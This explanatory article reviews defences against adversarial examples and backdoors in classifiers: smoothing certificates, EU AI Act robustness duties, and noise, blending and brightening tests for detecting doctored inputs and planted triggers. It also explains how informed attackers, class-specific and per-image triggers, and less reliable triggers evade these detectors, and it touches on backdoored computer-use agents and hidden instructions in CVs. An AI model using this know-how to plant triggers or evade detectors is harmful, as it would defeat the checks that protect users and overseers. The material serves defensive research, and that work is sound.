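With noise of strength 0.5 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. No perturbation shorter than that can change the smoothed classifier's answer, however the attacker chooses it. A perturbation of that length could change 100 colour values by about 16 brightness steps each.

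To see why, suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length D. The noisy copies are now centred on the altered photograph, so they fall in slightly different places. The proof asks how far the "gazelle" vote could possibly drop, given only that it was p before. The worst possible base classifier turns out to be linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Its vote drops to:

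Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 could reduce the vote from 90% to 68%, and one of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so "gazelle" keeps its majority at any shorter distance. (There is also a version of the formula that uses the probability of the second most common label, which can give a larger radius when the remaining votes are split.)

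Cohen and colleagues prove that no one can certify a larger radius from p alone. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its answers and the radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

Since p isn't known exactly in practice, the researchers used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p, accepting a 0.1% chance that the certificate would be wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is slightly less than four times the noise strength. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. A prediction alone, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer in 12% of cases because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to cause such refusals by making the vote nearly even.

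The results on ImageNet show how much accuracy the guarantee costs:

| Certified radius | Noise strength | Accuracy with no attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. The base classifier also needs training on noisy images, because one trained only on clean images may not label noisy ones consistently.

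The certificate doesn't protect the base classifier. A base classifier could label every image "gazelle" except in a tiny region around the original photograph, where it assigns the label "leaf". Noise at a strength of 0.5 moves a 224×224 image by about 194, so the noisy copies would practically never land in that region. The vote for "gazelle" would be almost unanimous, and the smoothed classifier would get a large certified radius, but the base classifier would label the original photograph "leaf". A developer who calculates the certificate and then runs the base classifier on its own to save time has no guarantee.

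Even for the smoothed classifier, the guarantee covers only perturbations below the certified length. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many colour values by large amounts, so the perturbation can easily exceed that length. The certificate also shows only that the label is stable, so the method will certify a wrong label, such as "leaf" for a gazelle, if most noisy copies of the image receive it.

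Some methods prove guarantees for a neural network itself, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that none had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. RobustBench includes a 2020 network for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Its developers could prove that 32.24% of its answers were correct and would stay correct under changes of up to 8/255, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. The two results nearly match, but the network labels only 44.73% of the images correctly even without an attack.

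Smoothing has also inspired defences for language models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes one of them, SmoothLLM, a randomized defence against jailbreaks.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

European law also separates accidental errors from attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in them or their surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples, poisoned training data and tampering with components trained by others.

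If a company tests a CV-screening system with typing errors and odd spacing, the results are relevant to paragraph 4 of Article 15. They are weak evidence of how the system would handle an applicant who hides instructions in white type, an attack that would come under paragraph 5. The company has to test such attacks directly. Article 15 doesn't set a pass mark for either kind of test.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts.

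## Can noise expose an input crafted to fool a classifier?

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a gazelle "leaf" can search for a tiny change that random noise would almost never produce. That rarity might help a tester detect the change. Suppose the altered photograph sits in a narrow region that the classifier labels "leaf", surrounded by images that it labels "gazelle". Adding a little random noise should then shift the scores back towards "gazelle". If the photograph really shows a leaf, the same noise should not favour any one other class. The tester could look for this shift without seeing the original photograph.

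Researchers still use this idea. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on medical scans, describes adding Gaussian noise of a few per cent to a scan and comparing the classifier's predictions before and after. The prediction for an unattacked scan should move only slightly and in no particular direction, while the prediction for an attacked scan should move back towards the one for the original.

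### Why noise might undo an attack

Adding noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in the image. Noise doesn't change a linear classifier's average log-odds, so a consistent shift towards the true class has to come from the network's nonlinearity.

Adding one more term to the earlier calculation for weak noise shows how this can happen. Let h(x) be the log-odds of the true class over the attacker's label, and add Gaussian noise of strength s to the doctored image x. The effect of the slopes still averages zero, but the effect of changes in the slopes does not:

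average change in h ≈ (s²/2) × (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here c₁ is the second derivative of h for the first colour value, meaning how fast that slope changes, and so on for the rest. If the attacker has pushed h down into a narrow valley, h rises in most directions, so most of the second derivatives are positive and noise increases h on average. For illustration, if the noise has strength 0.05 and every second derivative is 0.5, each colour value adds only about 0.0006 on average, but the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image together add about 1.9.

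In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found signs of such narrow regions, which they call "adversarial cones", in CIFAR-10 classifiers. When they moved away from doctored images in random directions, the average probability of the original class rose. Noise may favour the original class because the doctored images were much closer to their originals than to any other photograph in the dataset. With changes of up to 8/255, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the next nearest photograph.

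As the researchers added noise, the probability of the original class grew faster than that of its nearest rival, but it never became the highest. Classifying a noisy copy therefore doesn't generally recover the right answer. The doctored images were slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than the originals, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain why they are detectable.

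### The log-odds test

Because the label usually stays wrong, Roth and colleagues track the log-odds instead. Suppose the classifier gives a suspect image x the label y. For every other class z, the tester calculates D(x), the log-odds of z over y, which is negative because y has the highest logit. The tester then adds noise, written η, and records the change:

G = D(x + η) − D(x)

Some change is normal. Noise might raise the "forest" score of ordinary leaf photographs, for example. The tester therefore adds noise to clean training images of class y beforehand and finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change for each pair of classes. Standardising the suspect image's change shows how unusual it is:

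Z = (G − μ)/σ

The tester averages Z over many noisy copies of the suspect image and flags the image if the average for any class z reaches a threshold. Each pair of classes has its own threshold. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the false alarm rate, the share of clean images flagged, below a chosen limit.

Here is an invented example for a doctored gazelle that the classifier labels "leaf":

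| Class z | Log-odds over "leaf", no noise | Average with noise | Change | Mean change for clean leaf images | Standard deviation | Average Z | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | −3.0 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Teapot | −6.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The test flags the image because of the first row. The average log-odds are still negative after the noise, so most of the noisy copies may still be labeled "leaf", and a tester who counted flips could easily miss the attack. The first row also suggests the true label. Roth and colleagues trained a second, simpler classifier to use this information. It raised the accuracy of their largest CIFAR-10 network on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, close to the network's 96.2% on clean ones.

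The full test uses uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies of the input for each combination of noise type and strength. The final result is the majority verdict across all combinations. Using only the best combination and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster and reduced accuracy only slightly.

### The reported results and the informed attacker

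Roth and colleagues tested eight image classifiers, all from 2019 or earlier. They attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent, changing each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
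| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline result is 99% detection with a false alarm rate of about 1% on both datasets, though only the largest of the CIFAR-10 networks reached 99%. (How useful a 1% false alarm rate is depends on how rare attacks are.)

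The test also worked on other attacks. For the 7-layer network, it caught 96.1% of attacks that limited the length of the whole perturbation, with 1.0% false alarms. It caught 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, but with 4.8% false alarms.

In Roth and colleagues' own experiment, the test caught most but not all attacks designed to evade it. When the attacker accounted for the noise when designing the perturbation, the test caught 71.4% of attacks on the largest CIFAR-10 network, 75.5% on the 7-layer one and 81.3% on the smallest. False alarm rates were between 2.8% and 4.5%. These results support a weaker claim than the one they made, which was that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

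This attack also made the corrected labels less accurate, and the largest network scored 56.0% even with the correction. An adversarially trained version of the same network scored 55.2% under the ordinary attack, so most of the test's apparent advantage over adversarial training had disappeared, although the test still reduced accuracy on clean images by less.

Later evaluations overturned the claim. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) and *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) both report a 2020 finding by Tramèr and colleagues that an attacker can defeat the test by designing an image with it in mind.

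### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

A tester can also remove detail from an image instead of adding noise. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares a classifier's predictions for an image and for a simplified copy. The image can be simplified by allowing fewer shades of each colour, or by smoothing it, much as Hosseini and colleagues did when they restored the antelope's labels. If the attack depends on fine detail, simplifying the image should undo it and change the prediction.

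To score the difference, the tester adds up how much each class's probability changed, whether up or down. If "leaf" falls from 90% to 20% and "gazelle" rises from 10% to 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2. Xu and colleagues simplified each image in two or three ways and used the highest of the resulting scores, because a method that undoes one attack may not undo another. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in their training set scored above it.

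On new images, the method caught 98% of successful attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The false alarm rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Detection rates varied widely between types of attack. On CIFAR-10, the method caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks, but only 55% of attacks from a close relative of projected gradient descent and 21% from a simpler one-step version. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older attacks make larger changes, which are more likely to survive the simplification.

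Roth and colleagues compared their 99% on projected gradient descent with that 55%. The comparison makes their test look somewhat better than it should, because the networks were different and they had calibrated their thresholds on that attack. On Carlini–Wagner attacks, feature squeezing did slightly better than their test.

Xu and colleagues also tried an informed attacker, but only on handwritten digits. With no limit on the changes, the attacker succeeded 68% of the time, often with images that a person would find suspicious or unrecognisable. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time. They still concluded that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation".

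A more recent method, described in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), slides a covering patch across an image and scores how much the classifier's confidence drops. Adversarial images consistently scored higher than clean ones, so the method flags any image that scores above a threshold. Patches alone can change a classifier's answer, as the blacked-out squares did in the "crossword puzzle" example, so the tester needs to set the threshold using clean images covered in the same way.

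### Masking words in a text

Text has no direct equivalent of faint pixel noise. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) hide words one at a time and measure how much hiding each one changes the classifier's internal representation of the text. They designed the method for classifiers such as those that judge whether a review is positive or negative. An attacker might fool such a classifier by replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a typo.

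First, GPS ranks the words by importance. The best ranking method uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier is confident in its chosen label. The longer the gradient for a word's embedding, the more a small change in the embedding could affect that confidence. If the classifier splits a word into several tokens, GPS adds up their gradient lengths.

GPS then takes the 20 most important words and replaces each in turn with the classifier's placeholder for a hidden word. Let e be the average of the classifier's final hidden states for the whole text, and e′ the average with one word hidden. The sensitivity of that word is:

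s = 1 − (e·e′)/(|e| × |e′|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between e and e′, so the sensitivity is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens. If e is (3, 4) and e′ is (4, 3), both have length 5, so the fraction is 24/25 and the sensitivity is 0.04. Real values are usually smaller. An example in the extended version of Tuck and Verma (2025) starts with the sentence "The film was severely awful", where "awful" has a sensitivity of 0.014. When an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible", the new word has a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.010 for "film" and 0.012 for "severely".

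GPS lists the sensitivity and importance of each word in the order of the text, with zeros for words outside the top 20, and passes the list to a small neural network that processes it forwards and backwards. The alarm depends on the whole list, so a single high value is not enough to trigger it. Tuck and Verma trained this detector on 5,000 texts, half of them attacked, and tested it on 1,000 more.

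They repeated this for 18 combinations of two classifiers, three sets of texts (film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles) and three attacks. The classifiers, RoBERTa from 2019 and DeBERTa-v3 from 2021, are small language models trained to sort text. Every attacked text in the study had fooled the classifier.

#### A twofold difference in sensitivity

Hiding an important word changed the representation 1.93 times as much in attacked texts as in ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma argue that altered words are unusually sensitive, but choosing the 20 words at random gave almost the same ratio, 1.88. Attacked texts may therefore be more sensitive throughout, not just at the altered words. They were more sensitive than ordinary texts in only 89% of the experiments.

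The theory behind the method is uncertain too. Tuck and Verma assume that adversarial examples lie near decision boundaries, in places where the boundary curves sharply. But Roth and colleagues had found that doctored images were slightly farther from the boundary than their originals. Text attacks may behave differently, but the twofold difference doesn't show that nearness to a boundary causes it.

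The ranking matters more for the detector's accuracy. For each attack, these figures are averages over the six combinations of classifier and text collection. The last column shows results for a rival method that measures how sharply the classifier's loss can rise near the text.

| Attack | What it alters | GPS, important words | GPS, random words | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words, using alternatives that fit the context | 83% | 71% | 85% |
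| TextFooler | Words, using substitutes | 89% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 93% | 83% | 85% |

The accuracy of over 85% that Tuck and Verma report holds on average but not for every combination. On BERT-Attack, accuracy fell below 85% in five of the six combinations, and the lowest figure was 75.5%. Hiding fewer words hardly affects the results. GPS kept more than 98% of its performance when it hid only five words instead of 50.

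Accuracy figures also make the method harder to compare with the log-odds test. If half of the test texts were attacks, as the published figures suggest, an average accuracy of 88.5% means the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks average 11.5%. At that accuracy, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean missing 22% of attacks. Tuck and Verma give more detail for one variant with a slower ranking method. This variant caught 92% of TextFooler attacks on news articles, but only 77% of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged about 27% of the ordinary articles.

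#### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A useful detector has to catch attacks that were not in its training data. Tuck and Verma trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another, using the two sets of reviews. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
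|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |

A detector trained on TextFooler caught BERT-Attack almost as well as one trained on BERT-Attack itself. But a detector trained on DeepWordBug scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. If the test was evenly split between attacked and clean texts, flagging every text would have scored 0.667.

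Tuck and Verma explain this by saying DeepWordBug is the weakest attack, and that training on weak attacks does not prepare a detector for strong ones. They seem to use "weakest" to mean easiest to detect, so the explanation adds little. The switch from altered characters to altered words does not fully explain it either, since the same detector scored 0.875 on TextFooler, which also alters words.

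The detector did better with new kinds of text and new classifiers. When Tuck and Verma trained it on one set of reviews and tested it on the other, it scored 0.878 and 0.855 in the two directions. It scored 0.827 when moved from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, and 0.880 when moved from DeBERTa to RoBERTa.

GPS needs access to the classifier's internals and labelled attacks to learn from, so a tester can't use it unmodified on a commercial service that returns only labels. Tuck and Verma also don't report testing it against an attacker who knows about the detector. All three attacks aimed only to fool the classifier, as did the attacks on which the log-odds test had its best results.

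## Can noise expose a trigger planted in a classifier?

An attacker who has planted a backdoor can use the same trigger on any image, without searching for a new perturbation each time. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can examine either the classifier before anyone uses it or each image as it arrives.

### Raising the noise until the target class takes over

The titration test that Erichson and colleagues published in 2020 examines the classifier. The tester adds noise of strength s to a set of images and calculates the share that the classifier labels with high confidence:

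T = (noisy images with a top probability above γ) / (all noisy images)

The cut-off γ is 95% or 99%. If 189 of 1,000 noisy images get a top probability above 95%, the score T is 18.9%. Plotting T against s gives the titration curve.

A classifier has no good reason to be confident about an image that is mostly noise. In a small experiment with four classes, the researchers trained one network on clean images and another with their 3×3-pixel patch on 10% of the images. As they raised the noise strength from 0 to 10, the clean network's average logits barely changed, but the other network's drifted towards the target class, which the researchers call a "sink", whichever class the image came from. In larger networks with backdoors, the share of confident predictions rose quickly towards 100% as the noise increased, but in clean networks it rose slowly.

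Pure static gave almost the same scores as noisy photographs, so the tester doesn't need any images. These are the scores for static with γ at 95%:

| Images used in training | Network | Noise strength | Clean network | Networks with a patch backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
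| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

Another 15 networks had a watermark instead of a patch as the trigger, and all scored 100%. The researchers also made the patch fainter until the backdoor stopped working, and the score dropped at about the same point.

The test can also suggest where the trigger is. The tester calculates how steeply the logits respond to each pixel of a noisy image. In one backdoored ResNet, the steepest responses came from the lower right corner, where the patch had been.

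Each score took less than two seconds to compute. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method, takes about 1.3 hours because it searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign every image to that class. The two-second figure is for a single score at a noise strength the researchers had already chosen, but even a curve with 50 points would take less than two minutes.

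That choice of noise strength is the main weakness in the evidence. The researchers picked a strength at which the clean and backdoored networks differed greatly, after looking at the curves. The chosen strengths ranged from 4 to 100, so someone testing an unfamiliar network wouldn't know which to use without a trusted network of the same design for comparison. *STRIP* makes a similar objection to Neural Cleanse, arguing that a user who can train reference networks could probably train their own classifier and avoid the risk.

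There were also only five clean networks, one for each row of the table. Even if the test flags none of them, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A poorly trained network might also look like a sabotaged one. When the researchers tested a clean ResNet at different stages of training, its score rose with the noise in the early stages.

### Noise inside the network

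Ren and colleagues look for backdoors by adding noise to a network's activations. Once the noise drowns out the image, the output shows which classes the network predicts by default. They tested this on networks with five kinds of backdoor, using three combinations of network and dataset. Clean networks predicted many different classes. Backdoored networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, so the entropy of their predicted labels was close to zero.

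They suggest this happens because a backdoored network devotes too much of its capacity to the target class. If so, the effect should be weaker in smaller networks, and the shallower networks they tested did spread their answers more widely. The effect was also weaker in vision transformers. As the noise increased, the transformers' answers first gathered on the target class and then partly spread out again, so a tester who tried only very strong noise could miss the backdoor.

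Adding noise to input images did not reveal the target class in one set of tests on ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, because the networks' answers did not concentrate on that class. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Erichson and colleagues, who found the target class using input noise alone.

One possible explanation is that the noise was different. Ren and colleagues clipped every colour value to the range from 0 to 1, so once most values sit at a limit, stronger noise changes little. Erichson and colleagues used noise strengths of up to 100 and don't mention clipping. If they didn't clip, their networks received numbers far outside the range of any photograph. That is a legitimate test, but it wouldn't work on a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

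Ren and colleagues also found that strong input noise tended to make networks settle on one dominant class even without a backdoor, so this behaviour doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. Activation noise seems to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones better, but it requires access to the network's internals. The researchers present most of their results as graphs and don't give a false alarm rate for a fixed threshold.

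Random noise may not be the most efficient choice when the tester has that access. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for small changes to a network's weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, these errors tend to fall on the target class instead of spreading over the classes as they do in a clean network. The result varied a lot with the search's random starting point, so *BAN* adds a second step that separates the features used for normal classification from those used by the backdoor. Its detection rate was on average 9.99% higher than the best previous method's.

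*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) went back to random inputs but skipped most of the network. The tester sends random lists of numbers straight to the final layer, which turns features into class scores. If the score for any class exceeds a threshold, the tester flags the network and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

### Blending a suspect image with clean ones

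A tester who can't examine the classifier in advance can check images as they arrive, using the blending test from *STRIP*. A trigger that works on any image should still work on a blend, so the predictions should stay confident, with low average entropy.

Suppose an attacker has planted a trigger that makes a classifier label any image "leaf". With invented probabilities, a tester might get these results for a gazelle photograph with and without the trigger:

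| Image blended in | Prediction without the trigger | Entropy | Prediction with the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | Gazelle 60%, teapot 40% | 0.97 | Leaf 99.9%, teapot 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Airplane | Airplane 80%, gazelle 20% | 0.72 | Leaf 99%, airplane 1% | 0.08 |
| Forest | Forest 50%, gazelle 50% | 1.00 | Leaf 99.9%, forest 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Bird | Gazelle 90%, bird 10% | 0.47 | Leaf 99%, bird 1% | 0.08 |
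| Average | | 0.79 | | 0.05 |

The tester sets the threshold by running the procedure on clean images, without needing to see a trigger beforehand. The tester assumes that the clean images' entropies follow a bell curve, in which about 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If clean images average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, as in one of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. The test passes the ordinary gazelle at 0.79 and flags the other at 0.05.

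The paper tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five triggers, with 100 blends per image:

| Images | Trigger | Average entropy of clean images | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Large heart | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
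| Traffic signs | Small patch | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper summarises this as an overall miss rate below 1% for triggered images, which is true of the average but not of the small square. With no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate is probably below 0.15%, at least for those triggers and networks. The networks were very small even for 2019, with at most about 308,000 weights.

The handwritten digits also show a limit on how rare false alarms can be. Clean digits already have low entropy, so a false alarm rate of 0.05% would require a threshold below zero, and entropy cannot be negative.

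The test worked on triggers that defeat some other methods. It made no errors when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image, although such large triggers can evade Neural Cleanse. For a small trigger that was 90% transparent, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The test is also fast. With ten blends, enough for the traffic signs, it took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

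These results depend on the trigger working on images of any class, surviving the blending, and nearly always succeeding. The tester also needs a stock of clean images and the classifier's probabilities. In a test on a very small network, most of the triggered images that escaped detection had also failed to produce the attacker's label, so those misses would have done little harm.

### Too fragile or too stable

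Adversarial examples are often unusually unstable. When Roth and colleagues added weak noise to such images, the scores shifted back towards the original class. An image with a planted trigger is often unusually stable instead, because its label stays the same after a blend that would change almost any other image's label. An unusually low flip rate can therefore be a sign of manipulation, as can an unusually high one.

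The right perturbation depends on whether the tester is looking for predictions that change too much or too little. Weak noise should not change the label of an ordinary image, so a large shift is suspicious. Blending should change the label or at least make the classifier less certain, so a prediction that stays the same is suspicious. A tester can run both tests on every image, but if each has a 1% false alarm rate, together they may flag up to 2% of clean images.

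A single backdoor can make a network's predictions very unstable under noise for some images and very stable for others. In the titration experiments, noise pushed clean images towards the target class, so the backdoored network was less stable on them than a clean network would be. An image with the trigger is already in the target class and tends to stay there. A stable prediction on one image therefore doesn't mean that the network is stable in general. It also doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger, since a natural feature can sometimes make a prediction just as stable.

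Some methods use predicted probabilities instead of labels. *RPP* (2026), which presents its method as certified detection, adds Gaussian noise to an image and uses the change in these probabilities to decide whether the image contains a trigger.

### Text and sound

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) present a method called STRIP-ViTA in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. To test a text, it makes copies and replaces 70% of the words in each with distinctive words from other texts, because blending two sentences would produce nonsense. If the classifier keeps giving the same confident answer, the text probably contains a trigger. To test a recording, the method mixes it with other recordings, much like blending images.

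The researchers tested film reviews, complaints about financial products, and recordings of spoken digits. The trigger in the reviews was seven words at fixed positions, including "jerky" and "radiant". The trigger in the recordings was a burst of random noise. An LSTM is a network that processes words in order, while a convolutional network scans its input with small filters.

| Task | Network | Missed at 3% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
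|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints | LSTM | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints | Convolutional | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on the raw sound | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on an image of the sound | 5.45% | 7.75% |

Gao and colleagues give average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for sound, at a false alarm rate of 3%. Both averages are lower than the full results support. The text figure matches the average of 2.05% and 0.15%, which leaves out the worse result on complaints. The sound figure comes from only one of the two networks. The miss rates for sound also exclude triggered recordings that failed to produce the attacker's label, which is reasonable because those attacks hadn't worked. Counting them would raise 3.55% to 5.3%.

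The choice of replacement words strongly affected the results for film reviews, which the classifier labels either positive or negative. When the words came from both kinds of review, the test missed 10.3% of triggered reviews. Many of the words probably fit the label the classifier had already given, so even a clean review could keep its label. Taking words only from reviews of the opposite kind reduced the miss rate to 2.05%.

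Replacing 70% of the words also removes most of the trigger. On average, about two of the seven trigger words survive in each copy of a 100-word review, and about one copy in thirteen contains none of them. The test can work only if the classifier responds to part of the trigger. This may be why longer triggers, which leave more words behind, were generally easier to detect in the complaints.

Weaker backdoors were also harder to catch in images. The researchers downloaded a traffic-sign classifier in which someone else had planted a backdoor triggered by a white square of 2×2 pixels. The trigger worked 97.4% of the time, compared with 100% in their own image classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the test missed 7.3% of triggered images, including some on which the trigger had failed. An attacker who accepts a less reliable trigger may therefore gain some protection from this test.

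However, the clean images don't have to resemble the suspect one, so a tester who has none from the classifier's own field can use almost any others. The test made no errors when the researchers blended traffic signs with CIFAR-10 photographs, and vice versa.

### Making the image brighter

*SCALE-UP* (2023) needs no other images. The tester makes several brighter copies of the suspect image by multiplying all its pixel values by different factors, then checks the label of each copy. Predictions are more consistent for triggered images than for clean ones. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes SCALE-UP's score as the share of brighter copies that keep the original label. If four of five copies are still labelled "leaf", the score is 80%.

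This perturbation is deterministic, but like blending, it relies on a triggered prediction staying the same under a change that should disturb an ordinary one. *TED++* (2025) points out that the method is limited because an ordinary image file can't store a value above 255. A pixel with a value of 60 becomes 180 when tripled, but multiplying it by five gives 300, which is cut to 255. Large factors turn much of the picture white, and it loses its detail.

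*TED++* names IBD-PSC and TED as the most effective defences that followed. IBD-PSC avoids the limit on pixel values by scaling the network's parameters instead of the image.

The brightening test did badly in two comparisons from 2026. *STEP* (2026) tried it on a network that recognises speakers by voice, making the recordings louder instead of brighter. The test performed at chance level against all seven attacks. *STEP* attributes this to how image and sound models normalise their inputs. Image models normalise every input in the same way, so a brightened picture is still brighter afterwards. If a sound model adjusts each recording to a standard volume, making the recording louder has no effect, and the test gives every recording about the same score.

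*IDEA* (2026) tested the method on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The method raised no alarms on clean or triggered steps. The researchers had aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%, but the score can take only a few values. If a tester makes five copies of each input and more than 1% of clean inputs keep their label in all five, flagging just the inputs with the highest possible score would still produce too many false alarms. The threshold is then set at that maximum, which no input can exceed. More copies would allow finer scores, but they would help only if the clean and triggered scores differed.

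### Triggers that break the assumptions

The blending test fails most clearly when the trigger works only on certain classes. *STRIP* tested a trigger designed to make the classifier label images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse". It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered cat image with a truck can therefore weaken the trigger's effect and make the predictions less certain, as they would be for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a tester without triggered examples wouldn't know where to put the threshold. *STRIP* concludes that the method is not effective against such triggers.

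Other backdoors use a different trigger for each image. Xu and colleagues describe one such attack, IAD, whose designers checked whether a trigger made for one image would also work on another. Blending images could easily disrupt a trigger that depends on the rest of the picture. SSDT, a later attack, also uses a different trigger for each image but restricts the attack to certain classes. Both attacks violate the assumption that one trigger controls the output whatever else the image contains.

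Blending can also erase a trigger that works on every input. *When the World Lies* (2026) tried the blending test on world models, which predict what will happen next so that a machine can plan its actions. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00 for a patch but only 0.72 for a trigger made by adding a pattern to the input, so the test rated the clean input as more suspicious in about 28% of pairs.

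When the researchers measured the consistency of the model's internal representation instead of its planned actions, the AUC for the added pattern rose to 1.00. This also took much less computation, since the tester no longer had to run the planner on every blend. As with activation noise, however, the tester needs access to the model's internals.

For sound, blending still works well on simple triggers. In *STEP*'s comparison, it had an AUC of 99.97% for an added tone and 100% for an added natural sound. Other triggers transform the entire recording, for example by making it sound as if the speaker were in a particular room. A different method, which hides a tenth of a second at a time and looks for a change in the prediction, failed on these triggers because hiding one segment leaves the trigger in the rest of the recording.

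*IDEA* reports the weakest results for blending. The method caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other kind of trigger. These figures somewhat understate its usefulness because they include steps on which the agent ignored the trigger. A vision-language model used as a judge did no better overall, catching 48.1% of pop-up triggers and at most 2.8% of the others.

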